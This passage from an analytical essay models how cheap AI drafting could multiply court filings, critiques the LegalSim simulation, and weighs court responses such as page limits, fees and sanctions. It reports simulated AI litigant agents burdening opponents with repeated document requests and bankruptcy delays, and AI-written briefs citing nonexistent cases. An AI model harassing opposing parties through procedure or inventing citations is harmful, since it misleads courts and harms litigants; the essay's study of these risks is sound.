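| $10 | 2,500 | $25,000 | 50% |
| $1 | 25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |

When each side files 250 pages, neither can do better by changing only its own page count. At $100 a page, a side that files 300 pages instead raises its chance of winning to 54.5%, which is worth about $4,500, but the extra pages cost $5,000. If it files only 200, it saves $5,000 but loses about $5,600 in expected winnings. If both sides agreed to file one page each, they would keep their 50% chances and save nearly $50,000 between them, but each would then want to file a second page.

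This is a special case of a more general model in Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988). In the special case, the merits are even and both sides are equally good at turning money into arguments. In the general model, the volume of filings depends on the ratio of the stakes to the cost of legal work, so cutting the price of a page from $100 to $1 has the same effect as multiplying the stakes by a hundred. A $100,000 dispute would generate as much paperwork as a $10 million dispute did at the old price. At $1 a page, the caterer and the hotel, arguing over $9,000, would file 2,250 pages each.

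The model also suggests why both sides would end up automating. Suppose one side automates and pays $1 a page while the other still pays $100. The automated side files about 980 pages, the other about 10, and the automated side wins 99% of the time. The total is about 990 pages, only twice what it was when both sides paid $100. But the side still paying $100 can now expect to come out about $10 ahead, compared with $25,000 if it buys the same software. Once it does, the total jumps to 50,000 pages, so most of the increase in this model comes when the second side automates.

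The minimum cost of a page depends partly on whether a person reads it before filing. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and checks 20 pages an hour adds $15 to each page, however little the drafting costs. That alone would limit each side to about 1,700 pages in the $100,000 dispute. Litigators already report spending much of the time AI saves them checking for errors. An agent that files without a human check avoids that cost, which removes one of the main limits on volume.

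### Where the model breaks down

Judges don't decide cases by the number of pages filed. They dismissed the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-assisted more often, even though those complaints cited more law. Docket entries per self-represented case have risen 38%, far less than the hundredfold increase in the example. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five.

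In Katz's version of the model, the judge weighs the merits as well as the arguments. A strong case on one side reduces the volume of filings, but volume still rises in proportion as the cost per page falls. If one side's case is strong enough to win 80% of the time when both file equally, each side files 160 pages at $100 a page, compared with 250 in an even case. At $1 a page, each side files 16,000.

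Diminishing returns don't necessarily stop the growth either, because the simple model already includes them. When both sides have filed 250 pages, one more page raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. At 25,000 pages it adds only a thousandth of a point, but in a $100,000 case that is still worth $1, which is what the page costs. Filings stop growing as pages get cheaper only if an extra page eventually adds nothing to the chance of winning. That seems realistic for many disputes. The caterer has one contract, one banquet and perhaps five witnesses, so after 40 pages, another page from her software may not help her case.

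A judge who loses patience with long filings has a similar effect. If a 41st page makes the first 40 less persuasive, a sensible agent stops at 40, even if the extra page is free. This only works if the judge notices the length and holds it against the side responsible, so it fails if the judge reads a summary of both sides' papers and never sees how long they were.

The model also fails when courts limit pages, as Curl and colleagues recognize. With a limit of 25 pages and a cost of $1 a page, each side spends $25, and the savings from AI reach the clients. But courts usually apply page limits to individual documents, so an agent that can't write a longer motion can file another one. Unless the court also limits the number of motions, the same contest continues through additional filings.

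In the simple model, only the ratio of the two sides' pages counts, so a side that files nothing against one page is certain to lose. Hirshleifer showed that results can differ significantly if success depends instead on the difference between the two sides' efforts. A ten-page lead then helps as much at 25,000 pages as at 20, and a side that files nothing still has some chance of winning. If an extra page also adds less to the expected winnings than it costs, both sides may do best to file nothing. Nobody has measured which model is closer to how judges decide.

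The model also assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. If the loser had to pay both bills, the model would no longer put any limit on filing. An evenly matched side would pay for an extra page only when it lost, which is half the time, and the page would also improve its chance of avoiding the whole bill. One more page would therefore always be worth filing, however many the two sides had already filed. Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, find that whether such a rule is desirable depends heavily on how effectively spending improves a side's chance of winning. A loser-pays rule may also discourage people from bringing weak claims to court, which this calculation leaves out.

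With these qualifications, the model suggests that if extra filings keep helping even slightly, and nothing caps their number, a lower cost per page will mostly lead both sides to file more pages rather than spend less. Total spending stays exactly constant only in the simplest versions of the contest.

### A simulation of procedural tactics

In the contest model, filings matter only because they may persuade the judge. A litigant can also file something because answering it is expensive for the other side. *LegalSim*, Badhe's simulation of software litigants, focuses on this second use.

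The agents in *LegalSim* never write a document. At each turn, an agent picks one of 13 actions:

- request documents, or object to a request
- file a motion, or respond to one
- ask the judge to compel the other side to produce something, or to sanction it
- confer with the other side, or offer to settle
- cite a legal authority
- change the venue
- open a separate proceeding, such as a bankruptcy
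- withdraw
- do nothing

A rule engine then works out the consequences using rules that pair a condition with effects, such as adding to a party's costs or temporarily blocking certain moves. For example, if a defendant files for bankruptcy, the engine blocks motions and document requests for 60 turns, roughly as a real bankruptcy freezes other lawsuits. Separate rule files cover patent, tax, immigration and corporate disputes. A case ends when the parties settle, a party's budget runs out or the case reaches the turn limit.

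The judge consists of a few probabilities. A permissive version grants 65% of motions and has a sanction tendency of 0.25. A strict version grants 35% and has a sanction tendency of 0.70.

Badhe compared four ways of choosing moves. The first used hand-written rules. The second used GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to choose each move. In the third, a simple learning program chose a general tactic, such as delay or burdening the opponent, and GPT-4o chose a move to fit it. The fourth used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and trained for 300 cases against the hand-written rules.

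The simulation counted wins, with a settlement as half a win, and also gave each agent an "exploit score". The score rises when the opponent's fees and workload are high relative to the agent's own, and when the agent presses for settlement with a weak case. Sanctions against the agent lower it. The last column of the table gives a chess-style rating, which Badhe estimated from a league in which every method played every other.

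| Method | Win rate | Exploit score as plaintiff | League rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.742 | 1.3 | −97.6 |
| Learned tactic, then GPT-4o | 0.571 | 1.1 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.433 | 15.8 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.254 | 40.0 | −97.9 |

The sample case printed with the results shows how the tactics work. One side repeatedly requests documents, keeping each request moderate enough to avoid a sanction. Every request adds to the opponent's fees and workload, and between requests the first side offers to settle. The opponent files ordinary, reasonable protective motions and responses, which raise its costs further. Each step is permissible by itself, and a judge ruling on one request at a time might never object.

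That is a plausible weakness in real procedure, and human lawyers exploited it long before AI. The simulation gives much weaker support to Badhe's larger claim that agents discovered such tactics for themselves. The reinforcement learner earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own costs, so training rewarded it for being a nuisance. The prompt for GPT-4o called it an "adversarial litigation strategy assistant" and gave examples of good tactics, such as filing for bankruptcy to delay a case and citing a tax statute to obtain a stay, so an agent that used them was following its instructions.

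*LegalSim* flags a case as exploitative at an exploit score of 0.6, but an evenly matched case, in which both sides have the same fees and the same heavy workload, already scores almost 0.6 before anyone makes a settlement offer. This helps explain why, in the league results, every method was flagged in at least 95% of cases. The hand-written rules had by far the highest exploit scores, even though they learned nothing and lost most of their cases. These results suggest that running up the other side's costs takes no intelligence and does little to help win a case.

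The two rankings also contradict each other. Reinforcement learning has the best win rate, but its league rating is about as low as that of the hand-written rules. In direct play, it had an advantage only over those rules. A method with that record could average at most about 0.67 against its three opponents, even if it won every game against the weakest one, so its win rate of 0.742 must come from a different mix of games. Badhe explains the gap between the rankings by saying that the ratings reward methods that avoid severe losses, but that doesn't explain a win rate above 0.67. The order of the four methods is best left out of arguments about real litigation.

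A similar problem affects the finding most relevant to courts. The text reports that stricter sanctions reliably lower exploit scores, but in the accompanying table the average score is slightly higher when the judge is most inclined to sanction (25.7) than when least inclined (24.6), with wide margins of error around both. The hand-written rules, which can't learn from punishment, probably dominate these averages, so the test provides little evidence about whether sanctions would deter an agent that can learn.

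The largest limitation is that the simulated judge doesn't read the motions, so their quality has no effect on how often they succeed. The simulation also doesn't model a judge losing patience with a party or remembering a pattern of abuse. Badhe acknowledges that the judge is simplified and that the results use no real case data. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which might find subtler tactics or decline to use abusive ones.

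### Could agents settle instead?

Most lawsuits already end in a settlement or an early ruling, and good software might lead to earlier settlements. If both sides' agents can predict how the judge will rule, the parties have little reason to spend months litigating. They could agree on a figure before either side files anything, which would avoid an escalating exchange of filings.

The economics of settlement shows when this works. A plaintiff should accept any offer above what it expects to win in court, minus the cost of getting there. A defendant should pay anything up to what it expects to lose, plus its own costs. A deal is possible when

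(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × V ≤ the two sides' remaining costs

where each estimate is the probability that the plaintiff wins. In the $100,000 dispute, if each side would have to spend $25,000 to continue, they can settle unless their estimates differ by more than 50 percentage points. A plaintiff who thinks the chance is 70% and a defendant who thinks it is 40% have plenty of room for a deal.

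Better prediction helps settlement by bringing the two sides' estimates closer together, but cheaper litigation reduces what they save by settling. If continuing costs each side only $1,000, a gap of more than two percentage points between their estimates is enough to prevent a deal between parties who care only about money. Real litigants also settle to avoid risk, delay and publicity, so the threshold would be less sharp. Still, AI would have to improve predictions faster than it cuts costs for settlement to become easier.

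Whether cheap filing weakens the pressure to settle depends on whether the arms-race argument holds. If the contest model is right, each side still expects to spend $25,000 however cheap a page becomes, so the pressure to settle stays just as strong. If page limits or impatient judges keep the volume down, litigation becomes cheap, and the parties lose one of their main reasons to compromise. Cases could then get shorter while more of them go to a ruling.

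The estimates may also fail to converge. Liu and colleagues describe research in which several AI agents deliberate about a case and predict judgments more accurately than simpler systems. But even an excellent predictor needs the facts, and early in a dispute each side has documents that the other has not seen. The hotel's agent, for example, may know that a manager signed for the food on time. Two accurate agents with different evidence will reach different estimates, and a major purpose of discovery is to exchange that evidence. A chatbot that tells its user what the user wants to hear would widen the gap. Even if both sides consulted the same model, they might ask it different questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which discusses model output as evidence in court, warns that people can subtly steer a model toward a desired answer.

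A settlement can also reflect unequal costs more than the merits. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100,000, but continuing would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $25,000. The plaintiff should accept anything above $49,000, and the defendant should pay up to $75,000. If they split the difference, the defendant pays $62,000 for a claim that both value at $50,000. Equal access to software would remove this distortion. An agent that is good at raising the other side's costs would increase it, and the court would see only that the parties had settled.

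There is little direct evidence on agents settling disputes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) introduces AgentMediation, a system in which language models play the people in a mediation. Its dataset contains 330 real civil disputes, which makes it more realistic than the invented games in much negotiation research, and researchers can change one factor at a time to see how the outcome shifts. But the simulated parties have no money at stake and no lawyer's bill to avoid, and the settlement argument depends on both. *LegalSim* can't test that argument either, because a settlement offer from a party with a weak case raises that party's exploit score, even if the offer is fair.

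A better experiment would give two agents different documents from the same real dispute, charge each for every filing, and let them settle at any point. Researchers could then lower the price of a filing and see whether the agents settled sooner or fought longer. They would also need to record what the agents filed before settling. Katz notes that parties who expect to settle often spend heavily first, hoping to improve the terms, so a high settlement rate wouldn't necessarily mean few filings.

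Accurate prediction should remove the one-sided disputes first and leave the close ones, which attract the most legal work in Katz's model. In that model, each side files about five times as many pages when the odds are even as when one side has a 95% chance of winning. Lower drafting costs also bring in disputes that nobody would previously have taken to court. *Generative Gap Filling* leaves AI's combined effect on which disputes get litigated to a separate analysis. The added work could easily offset the reduction from settlements. If agents settled nine out of ten cases that now reach a judge, and the tenth produced a hundred times as many pages, the judge would have ten times as much to read.

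## Can human judges read everything that would be filed?

A language model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words a second, since a token is a word or part of one. A person reads about four words a second, so one running copy writes as fast as 18 people can read. Because the model also runs at night and on weekends, keeping up with it for a year would take about 80 full-time readers. These speeds are round assumptions, but even if people read twice as fast, it would still take about 40. Lawyers facing AI-assisted opponents already notice the pace, and one told Bloomberg Law that responses to her side's filings were arriving "within an hour".

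A judge has to read only what the parties file. In the contest model, the two sides of a $100,000 dispute file a combined 500 pages when each page costs $100, and 50,000 pages when each page costs $1. At two minutes a page, which leaves a little time to think or check a citation, a judge would need about 17 hours to read 500 pages and nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to read 50,000. One copy of the AI model could write the 50,000 pages in a little over two days, assuming 300 words a page.

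### How much time a judge has for each case

The federal trial courts, or district courts, have 677 judgeships. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), they received 678 new matters per judgeship in the year to June 30, 2026, including 530 civil cases. They finished 581 matters per judgeship and had 847 pending at the end of the year. The load varies widely by district. Maine, for example, had 293 new matters per judgeship, and western New York had 1,017.

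New matters rose 18.8% in that year, but AI was probably not the main reason. Prisoners' petitions made up 106,497 of the 359,059 civil cases, and the fastest growth was in petitions from people in immigration detention. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) shows that those petitions rose more than 8,500% from a year earlier. The courts also received slightly more matters in the year to June 2021 than in the latest year.

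Suppose a judge works 2,000 hours a year. Divided among 581 finished matters, that is about 3.4 hours each for reading, hearings, trials and writing decisions. If half of that time goes to reading, the judge can read about 50 pages per matter.

The best official estimate of the time cases need is considerably higher, though it is old. The Federal Judicial Center's *2003–2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study* (2004) put the median across case types at 441 minutes of judge time, or more than seven hours. An ordinary contract case took 537 minutes and a patent case 2,080. GAO, Congress's audit office, expressed doubts about the method in *Federal Judgeships*. The 2004 study added up estimates for separate tasks, drawing partly on existing databases, whereas an earlier study had used the time judges recorded on specific cases.

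The gap between 3.4 hours and seven probably exists partly because other people do some of the work. Ballotpedia's *United States federal courts* counts 590 magistrate judges, whom district judges appoint for eight-year terms. If they took an equal share of every case, the time available would rise to about 6.4 hours. Senior judges, who have partly retired, also hear cases. Law clerks read filings too, though the judge then depends on the clerk's account of them.

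### Why a small increase can cause a long wait

A court can run close to its limit for years and then fall behind quickly. The simplest model of a queue explains how. Cases reach one judge at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the judge can finish μ a year. In the long run, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in years, is

1/(μ − λ)

Suppose the judge can finish 450 cases a year, which is close to the workload at which the courts usually ask for another judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025) gives that threshold as 430 "weighted" cases per judgeship, where a complex case counts for more than a simple one.

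| New cases a year (λ) | Spare capacity | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 cases | 7 days |
| 445 | 5 cases | 73 days |
| 449 | 1 case | 1 year |
| 500 | none | keeps growing |

If a judge can decide 450 cases a year, an 11% increase in filings, from 400 to 445, makes the wait ten times as long. When a long trial leaves 20 extra cases waiting, the judge clears them in about five months at 400 filings a year but needs four years at 445, and something else will cause a delay before then. Above 450, the backlog never stops growing. At 500, it grows by about 50 cases a year and reaches some 250 after five years, which is nearly seven months of work.

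Longer court papers also lengthen the wait, by lowering μ. If each case takes 10% more of the judge's time, the judge can finish only 409 cases a year, and with 400 arriving, the wait rises from 7 days to 40. If each case takes 15% more, the judge can finish only 391 a year, and the backlog keeps growing.

The model covers only the wait for the judge, whereas real civil cases take a median of 6.9 months, partly because the parties need time to exchange evidence. It also leaves out settlement, which ends most cases, often before the judge has done much work on them. A real backlog would grow more slowly than in the model because judges can work longer hours or write shorter decisions when they are busy, and some litigants give up when the wait gets too long. Priority rules mostly shift delay from some cases to others. Courts generally put criminal cases first, so people with civil cases would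 bear most of the delay.

The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue near full capacity can take a decade or more to approach. The steady case durations that Shah and Levy found are therefore reassuring about the present but weak evidence that the courts have capacity to spare.

Britain's employment tribunals, which hear workplace disputes, have already fallen behind. Their backlog grew in one year from 444,000 open cases to 491,000, according to HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk*. The law firm BTO, in *When ChatGPT writes a grievance*, cites a 39% annual rise in single claims and a 55% rise in open cases, to about 64,000. The 491,000 figure presumably includes group claims, which can cover thousands of workers. HRreview and BTO both suspect that AI is adding to the load, but the tribunals also had serious delays after the pandemic,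 and neither source separates AI's effect from the pandemic's.

### What judges say about the load

Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of Minnesota's federal district court, has called the surge in AI-assisted filings from people without lawyers "an existential threat to the federal courts", a remark that ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* quotes from The New York Times. Steven Donohue, the staff attorney who reviews self-represented filings for the same court, noticed a rise of roughly 50% in such filings from people outside prison starting around March 2025, according to a quotation in Simple Justice's *Will AI Overwhelm The Legal System?*.

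A case in Schiltz's court shows what the extra work involves. Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge with a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed in less than a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. According to TechSpot, someone had to read each filing, and a clerk had to caption it and enter it on the public docket. AI had added to the paperwork, but the court dismissed the case again. Schiltz ordered that anything further be "shredded without any additional notice".

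Appeal judges have made similar complaints. A Florida court wrote in September 2026 that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin called judges "a limited human resource" and warned that they will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She has also seen more submissions that are too long, aggressive in tone or impossible to understand (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). If she is right about the lack of time, judges may write shorter reasons before they openly stop reading filings.

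Other judges see some benefit. Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, said that people without lawyers are filing "better pleadings" and more informed responses to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A clear account of the facts and a response that addresses the motion should make a case easier to decide. But Scanlon also described a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until she found that it cited cases that do not exist. A judge who can't trust a well-written brief has to check its citations, which takes up some of the time the clearer writing saved.

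A British employment judge received four documents totalling 47 pages, apparently composed by AI, on a single request to reconsider a ruling. According to the Law Gazette, she found them long and highly repetitive, and said one document in the party's own words would be easier to understand. At two minutes a page, they would have taken her more than an hour and a half to read.

These accounts are better evidence of the burden than of its cause. The Florida court blamed "AI slop", but the lawyer it criticized denies using AI to write court filings, and Griffin only suspects that AI wrote some of the material she describes. Published complaints are also a skewed sample, because a judge who receives a clear, accurate, AI-assisted brief has little reason to mention it. The judge in Garfield's winning case did not comment on the software.

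### Would more judges solve the problem?

Courts cannot add district judges on their own. Congress sets the number of judgeships, the president nominates people to fill them, and the Senate confirms them. The last big expansion came in 1990, when Congress added 85 judgeships, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judiciary leaders ask Congress to create new judgeships after Biden vetoed bill*. Congress has created no new district judgeships since 2003, according to the findings of a bill in the Congressional Record (2024). U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress* (2025) reports that district court filings have risen 37% since 1990.

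That bill, the JUDGES Act, would have added 66 district judgeships over ten years. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 236 to 173. The Judicial Conference (2024), which makes policy for the federal courts, urged President Biden to sign it, but he vetoed it a week later. In 2025, the Conference asked for 69 new district judgeships, and members of the House reintroduced the bill. In May 2026, the Federal Bar Association (2026) had no progress in the House to report, and 33 existing district judgeships were vacant.

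Adding a modest number of judges would help a great deal if the overload were small. The bill would have raised capacity by about 10%. In the queue model, raising capacity (μ) from 450 to 495 cases a year when 445 arrive cuts the wait from 73 days to 7. The cost would also be small for a national government. The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 4199, JUDGES Act of 2024* (2024) estimated $98 million in direct spending and $251 million in appropriations through 2034. If the judges had taken office at a steady pace, about 33 would have been serving on average, so each would have cost roughly $1 million a year, presumably including staff.

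If the caseload doubled, the courts would need 677 extra judges, who would cost about $0.7 billion a year at that price. If it grew fivefold, they would need 2,700 extra judges, at $2.7 billion a year. If reading grew a hundredfold, as in the contest model, they would need about 67,000 extra judges, at $67 billion a year.

A judge who costs $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $500 an hour, or about $17 for each page read. The public would pay about $17 for a judge to read a page that costs a litigant $1 to file. Reading all 50,000 pages in the $100,000 dispute would cost more than $800,000.

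Simple Justice, a blog by a practicing lawyer, also objects that more judges would probably attract more litigation. That seems likely to some extent, since delay deters some people from suing. But some of the extra cases would have merit, so this is a better argument against expecting short queues than against hiring judges. Cost is a stronger objection. Hiring can keep up if filings rise by tens of percent, and perhaps if they double and Congress is willing, but not if they grow as much as they could when drafting costs almost nothing.

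### Which cases could judges still read in full?

Whether judges can read everything depends partly on how much of their time reading already takes. If it takes half, doubling the number of pages would leave no time for hearings or decisions. If judges need to keep at least a quarter of their time for that other work, they can read at most 50% more than they do now. If reading takes only a quarter of their time now, the same two limits are four times and three times the present volume. Judges could read ten times as much only if reading now takes less than a tenth of their time, which is hard to believe because they decide so many motions on written filings alone.

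Shah and Levy's figures suggest that volume has already moved some way toward these limits. Before AI, self-represented cases produced about a tenth of the early docket entries in the civil cases they studied. By the second quarter of 2025, entries from self-represented cases had grown by 158%, and entries per fully represented case had grown by 23%. Together, these imply an overall increase of nearly 40%. More than half of that increase comes from fully represented cases, although judges complain mostly about people without lawyers. If pages rose in step with entries and reading used to take half of a judge's time, it would now take nearly 70%. The two- to fivefold rise that Arbel estimates would bring civil cases to the limit or well past it.

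The room for growth also differs by type of case. The table uses the Federal Judicial Center's old figures for judge time and assumes that judges spend half of that time reading, at two minutes a page.

| Type of case | Judge time per case | Pages a judge could read |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of overpayments and student loans | 44 minutes | 11 |
| Foreclosure | 2 hours 22 minutes | 35 |
| Social Security | 4 hours 37 minutes | 69 |
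| Ordinary contract | 8 hours 57 minutes | 134 |
| Employment discrimination | 12 hours 15 minutes | 184 |
| Patent | 34 hours 40 minutes | 520 |

Judges should still be able to read everything filed in disputes with few facts. If the caterer and the hotel each stop at 40 pages because writing more would not help them, a judge can read all 80 pages in under three hours. Filings in Social Security cases are also fairly unlikely to become too long to read, because the judge reviews an agency's decision on an existing record, and software can lengthen the arguments but not the record.

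Debt cases are short but can arrive in huge numbers. A judge who spent 44 minutes on each and did nothing else could handle about 2,700 a year, and one large collector could file that many. The number of cases would keep judges from reading everything, even if no complaint got any longer.

Civil-rights and employment cases are likely to be the first in which judges can't read everything filed, because both the number of cases and the work in each are growing. Each judgeship received about 84 new civil-rights cases, including employment discrimination cases, in the latest year. At 12 hours each, they would already take half of a judge's working year. In the "simple" half of Shah and Levy's categories, which includes these cases, early entries per self-represented case rose 48%, and the total per court rose 179%. In the "complex" half, entries per self-represented case barely changed.

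Patent cases and other high-stakes business disputes have the most room for filings per case, and there are few of them. Each judgeship receives about 26 intellectual-property cases of all kinds a year. But the parties can afford the best software and have the most to gain from using it. A single dispute that reached 50,000 pages would take one judge nearly a year to read.

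## Can courts limit the volume without shutting out good claims?

Courts that cannot read every filing can try to make people file less. They have done this before, and Yonathan Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), expects them to do it again. Arbel fears that when AI lets people sue for the first time, their rights will have shrunk by the time they get to court.

### Legal thermostats

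Arbel argues that judges and legislators regulate caseloads much as a thermostat regulates temperature. When lawsuits outgrow the courts' capacity, they adjust whatever they control, such as fees, the detail a complaint needs, the proof a plaintiff needs, or the scope of the right itself. Filings fall, but some of the people who stop filing had good claims.

One of Arbel's examples is a pair of Supreme Court decisions, *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009). Before them, a complaint survived if any set of facts could support it. Since then, plaintiffs have had to state facts that make the claim plausible. The Court was largely worried about the cost of discovery. According to a study Arbel cites, the decisions had little effect on filing except among plaintiffs without lawyers, who also faced more dismissals.

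The other example is the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed after a spike in inmate lawsuits in the early 1990s. It makes prisoners finish the prison's own complaint procedure before they sue. Arbel's evidence that such requirements filter out claims comes from employment discrimination, where workers must first go to a federal agency. One study found that 16% of those claims reach federal court. Arbel's own estimate is 3.6% of the complaints the agency left unresolved, but the figures given (17,270 lawsuits and about 349,310 unresolved complaints) work out to 4.9%. Neither estimate shows how many of the claims that didn't reach court were good, or how many people would have given up without the requirement.

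These examples show that lawmakers and judges consider caseloads when they change the rules, but not that courts keep adjusting them to reach a target caseload. The most worrying part of the argument has the best support, since *Twombly* and *Iqbal* were hardest on people without lawyers, who probably have the most to gain from AI.

Arbel thinks thermostat adjustment is the most likely response but an undesirable one, and compares it with four others. Courts could wait, since they absorbed earlier technology such as online legal databases without disaster. Arbel replies that useful preparation takes time, and invites readers to treat the article's central claim as disproved if AI has had no meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years. The rise in self-represented cases already makes that outcome unlikely. Courts could also ban AI or make people disclose their use of it, but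 a ban would take the technology away from those with the most to gain from it.

Arbel doubts that governments will spend much more on courts, and shows how little money there is to redirect. American legal aid receives about $2.7 billion a year and the federal courts $9.4 billion, so giving the courts all of legal aid's money would raise their budget by less than 30%. Arbel instead prefers to give judges AI tools of their own so that they can handle more cases.

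Arbel reaches this conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives, so it depends on how badly they perform. Some get little attention. Page limits appear in a footnote, and grouping similar cases is not among the five strategies.

### Limits on pages and motions

Many courts limit the length of a motion. In April 2026, Judge Virginia Kendall struck a motion from a woman who was suing Cook County, Illinois, without a lawyer. The local limit is 15 pages. Her motion ran to 21 double-spaced pages and her two reply briefs to 46 and 26, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026). Kendall wrote in *Obi v. Cook County* (2026) that she would normally give a self-represented plaintiff some leeway on length, but many of this plaintiff's citations were also fictitious.

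Word limits are meant to reduce how much a judge has to read, and they still do so when litigants use AI to meet them. Arbel objects that the limits are not "AI-proof", because AI is good at summarizing, but if software cuts a 40-page motion to 15 pages, the judge has only 15 pages to read. AI also makes the limits fairer, because many people without lawyers lack the skill to shorten a long story.

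A litigant can more easily get around the limit by filing more documents. The Daily Record (2026) reported that Judge Adam Abelson, in a Maryland case, described an "avalanche of filings" that included a motion to exceed the page limit and another for a "Complete Reset of these Proceedings". The court must rule on each motion, even if it denies it.

A page limit on the whole case would be harder to get around. On the rough figures used earlier, a judge has time to read about 180 pages in an employment discrimination case, so each side could have 90 to use as it liked. An agent that used 60 on a motion to dismiss would have 30 left for everything else, which would give it a reason to file only its best arguments. Some good claims need more room, so the judge would have to be able to extend the limit.

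Litigants can get around a per-case limit by splitting one dispute into several cases. Brazilian courts already see this, and the state court of Amazonas issued guidance on it in *Prevenção e Combate ao Fracionamento Indevido de Demandas* (2025). Page limits also don't prevent large numbers of separate disputes.

### Filing fees

A filing fee restores some of the cost of suing that AI removes. According to Arbel, American fees range from under $100 for some small claims to over $400 for a federal civil case. A fee deters plaintiffs who expect to gain less than the fee, but it also stops people who can't afford it, however strong their claims.

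The table shows four hypothetical claims that software could prepare for almost nothing. It assumes that filers care only about money and that a winner gets the filing fee back from the loser, as is usual in American courts.

| Claim | Chance of winning | $30 fee | $400 fee | $3,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative claim for $500 | 5% | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Speculative claim for $50,000 | 5% | filed | filed | dropped |
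| Company's claim for a $2,000 debt | 90% | filed | filed | filed |
| Claim for $2,000 in unpaid wages, by a worker with $150 to spare | 80% | filed | cannot pay | cannot pay |

A $30 fee is enough to stop the small speculative claim, and the worker can still sue. But any fee high enough to stop the speculative $50,000 claim also stops the worker. The debt collector files whatever the fee is. If it were $3,000, a debtor who lost would owe that on top of the $2,000 debt, for a total of $5,000.

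Arbel argues that poor people have trouble borrowing to pay the fee, even for a strong case, and that losing such a case is much more dangerous with a loan to repay. Courts can waive the fee instead, as federal courts often do for people without lawyers. This lets a worker who can't pay file a claim, but software can fill out the waiver form as easily as the complaint, so the court has to check who is really poor.

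Charging for extra pages would be fairer than charging more to sue. Suppose each side could file 40 pages free and paid $17 for every page after that, about what it costs to have a judge read it. The caterer and the hotel, who need about 40 pages each, would pay nothing extra. In the contest model of a $100,000 dispute, each extra page would cost $18 instead of $1, so each side would file about 1,400 pages instead of 25,000. That is still far too many, but the two sides would pay about $46,000 toward the cost of reading them.

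Such a charge would also make litigants consider whether a motion is worth filing. Minh Vu, a lawyer who defends companies against disability-access claims, told Bloomberg Law that opponents using AI no longer worry about the cost or time of litigation. The main drawback is that a rich party could buy more of the judge's attention than a poor one.

### Orders against one person

Courts can also stop a particular person from filing without a lawyer's signature. On November 18, 2026, a Florida appeals court ordered the clerk to reject further filings from Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer convicted of fraud, unless a Florida lawyer in good standing signs them. Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025 (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In May, a Florida panel had set the same condition for another self-represented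 man (Perez, 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*).

Some protections exist against overuse of filing bars. Before the Florida Supreme Court barred a man named Arce in 2026, it gave him a chance to explain why it should not. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal confined its order in *Carlos E. Gutierrez v. in Re* (2024) to one probate matter, so the order did not affect any other claim Gutierrez might have.

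These orders come late; Jones had already been filing for a year and a half. Requiring a lawyer's signature can also amount to a complete ban, because many people, like Nan Zhong in the university admissions dispute, can't find a lawyer to take their case. It would be safer to let the person ask a judge for permission in a one-page request, although someone would have to read each request.

A per-person limit on cases works against one persistent litigant, but not against an agent that acts for many people. If each person could bring three cases a year, a platform with 10,000 customers could bring 30,000. The court could limit the platform instead, but then a customer with a good claim might lose the chance to sue because other customers had used up the quota.

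An agent could also file under someone else's name. In *Andre v. Warden*, a federal judge in Connecticut suspected that a prisoner was not signing his own papers, because the signatures were electronic images and the filings were unusually well written for someone without a lawyer. Good writing is becoming a poor reason for suspicion, because anyone with a chatbot can now produce it.

### Sanctions

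Judges can punish bad filings after the fact, but they tend to be lenient with people who have no lawyer. Kendall's $5,000 fine in the Cook County case was fairly heavy. In Oklahoma, a school district's lawyers asked for $7,000 for the time they spent on an employee's AI-assisted motion with invented cases, and the judge fined the employee $500, according to Bloomberg Government. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges have also avoided large fines for non-lawyers.

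Fines deter less when judges rarely impose them. If judges fine one bad filing in 20, a $500 fine adds an average of only $25 to the expense of each bad filing, and someone with no money may ignore it. Lawyers have more to lose, including their licenses. Even so, a Florida appeals court reported in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) that by August 2026 Charlotin's database listed 497 American cases of lawyers relying on material that AI had made up.

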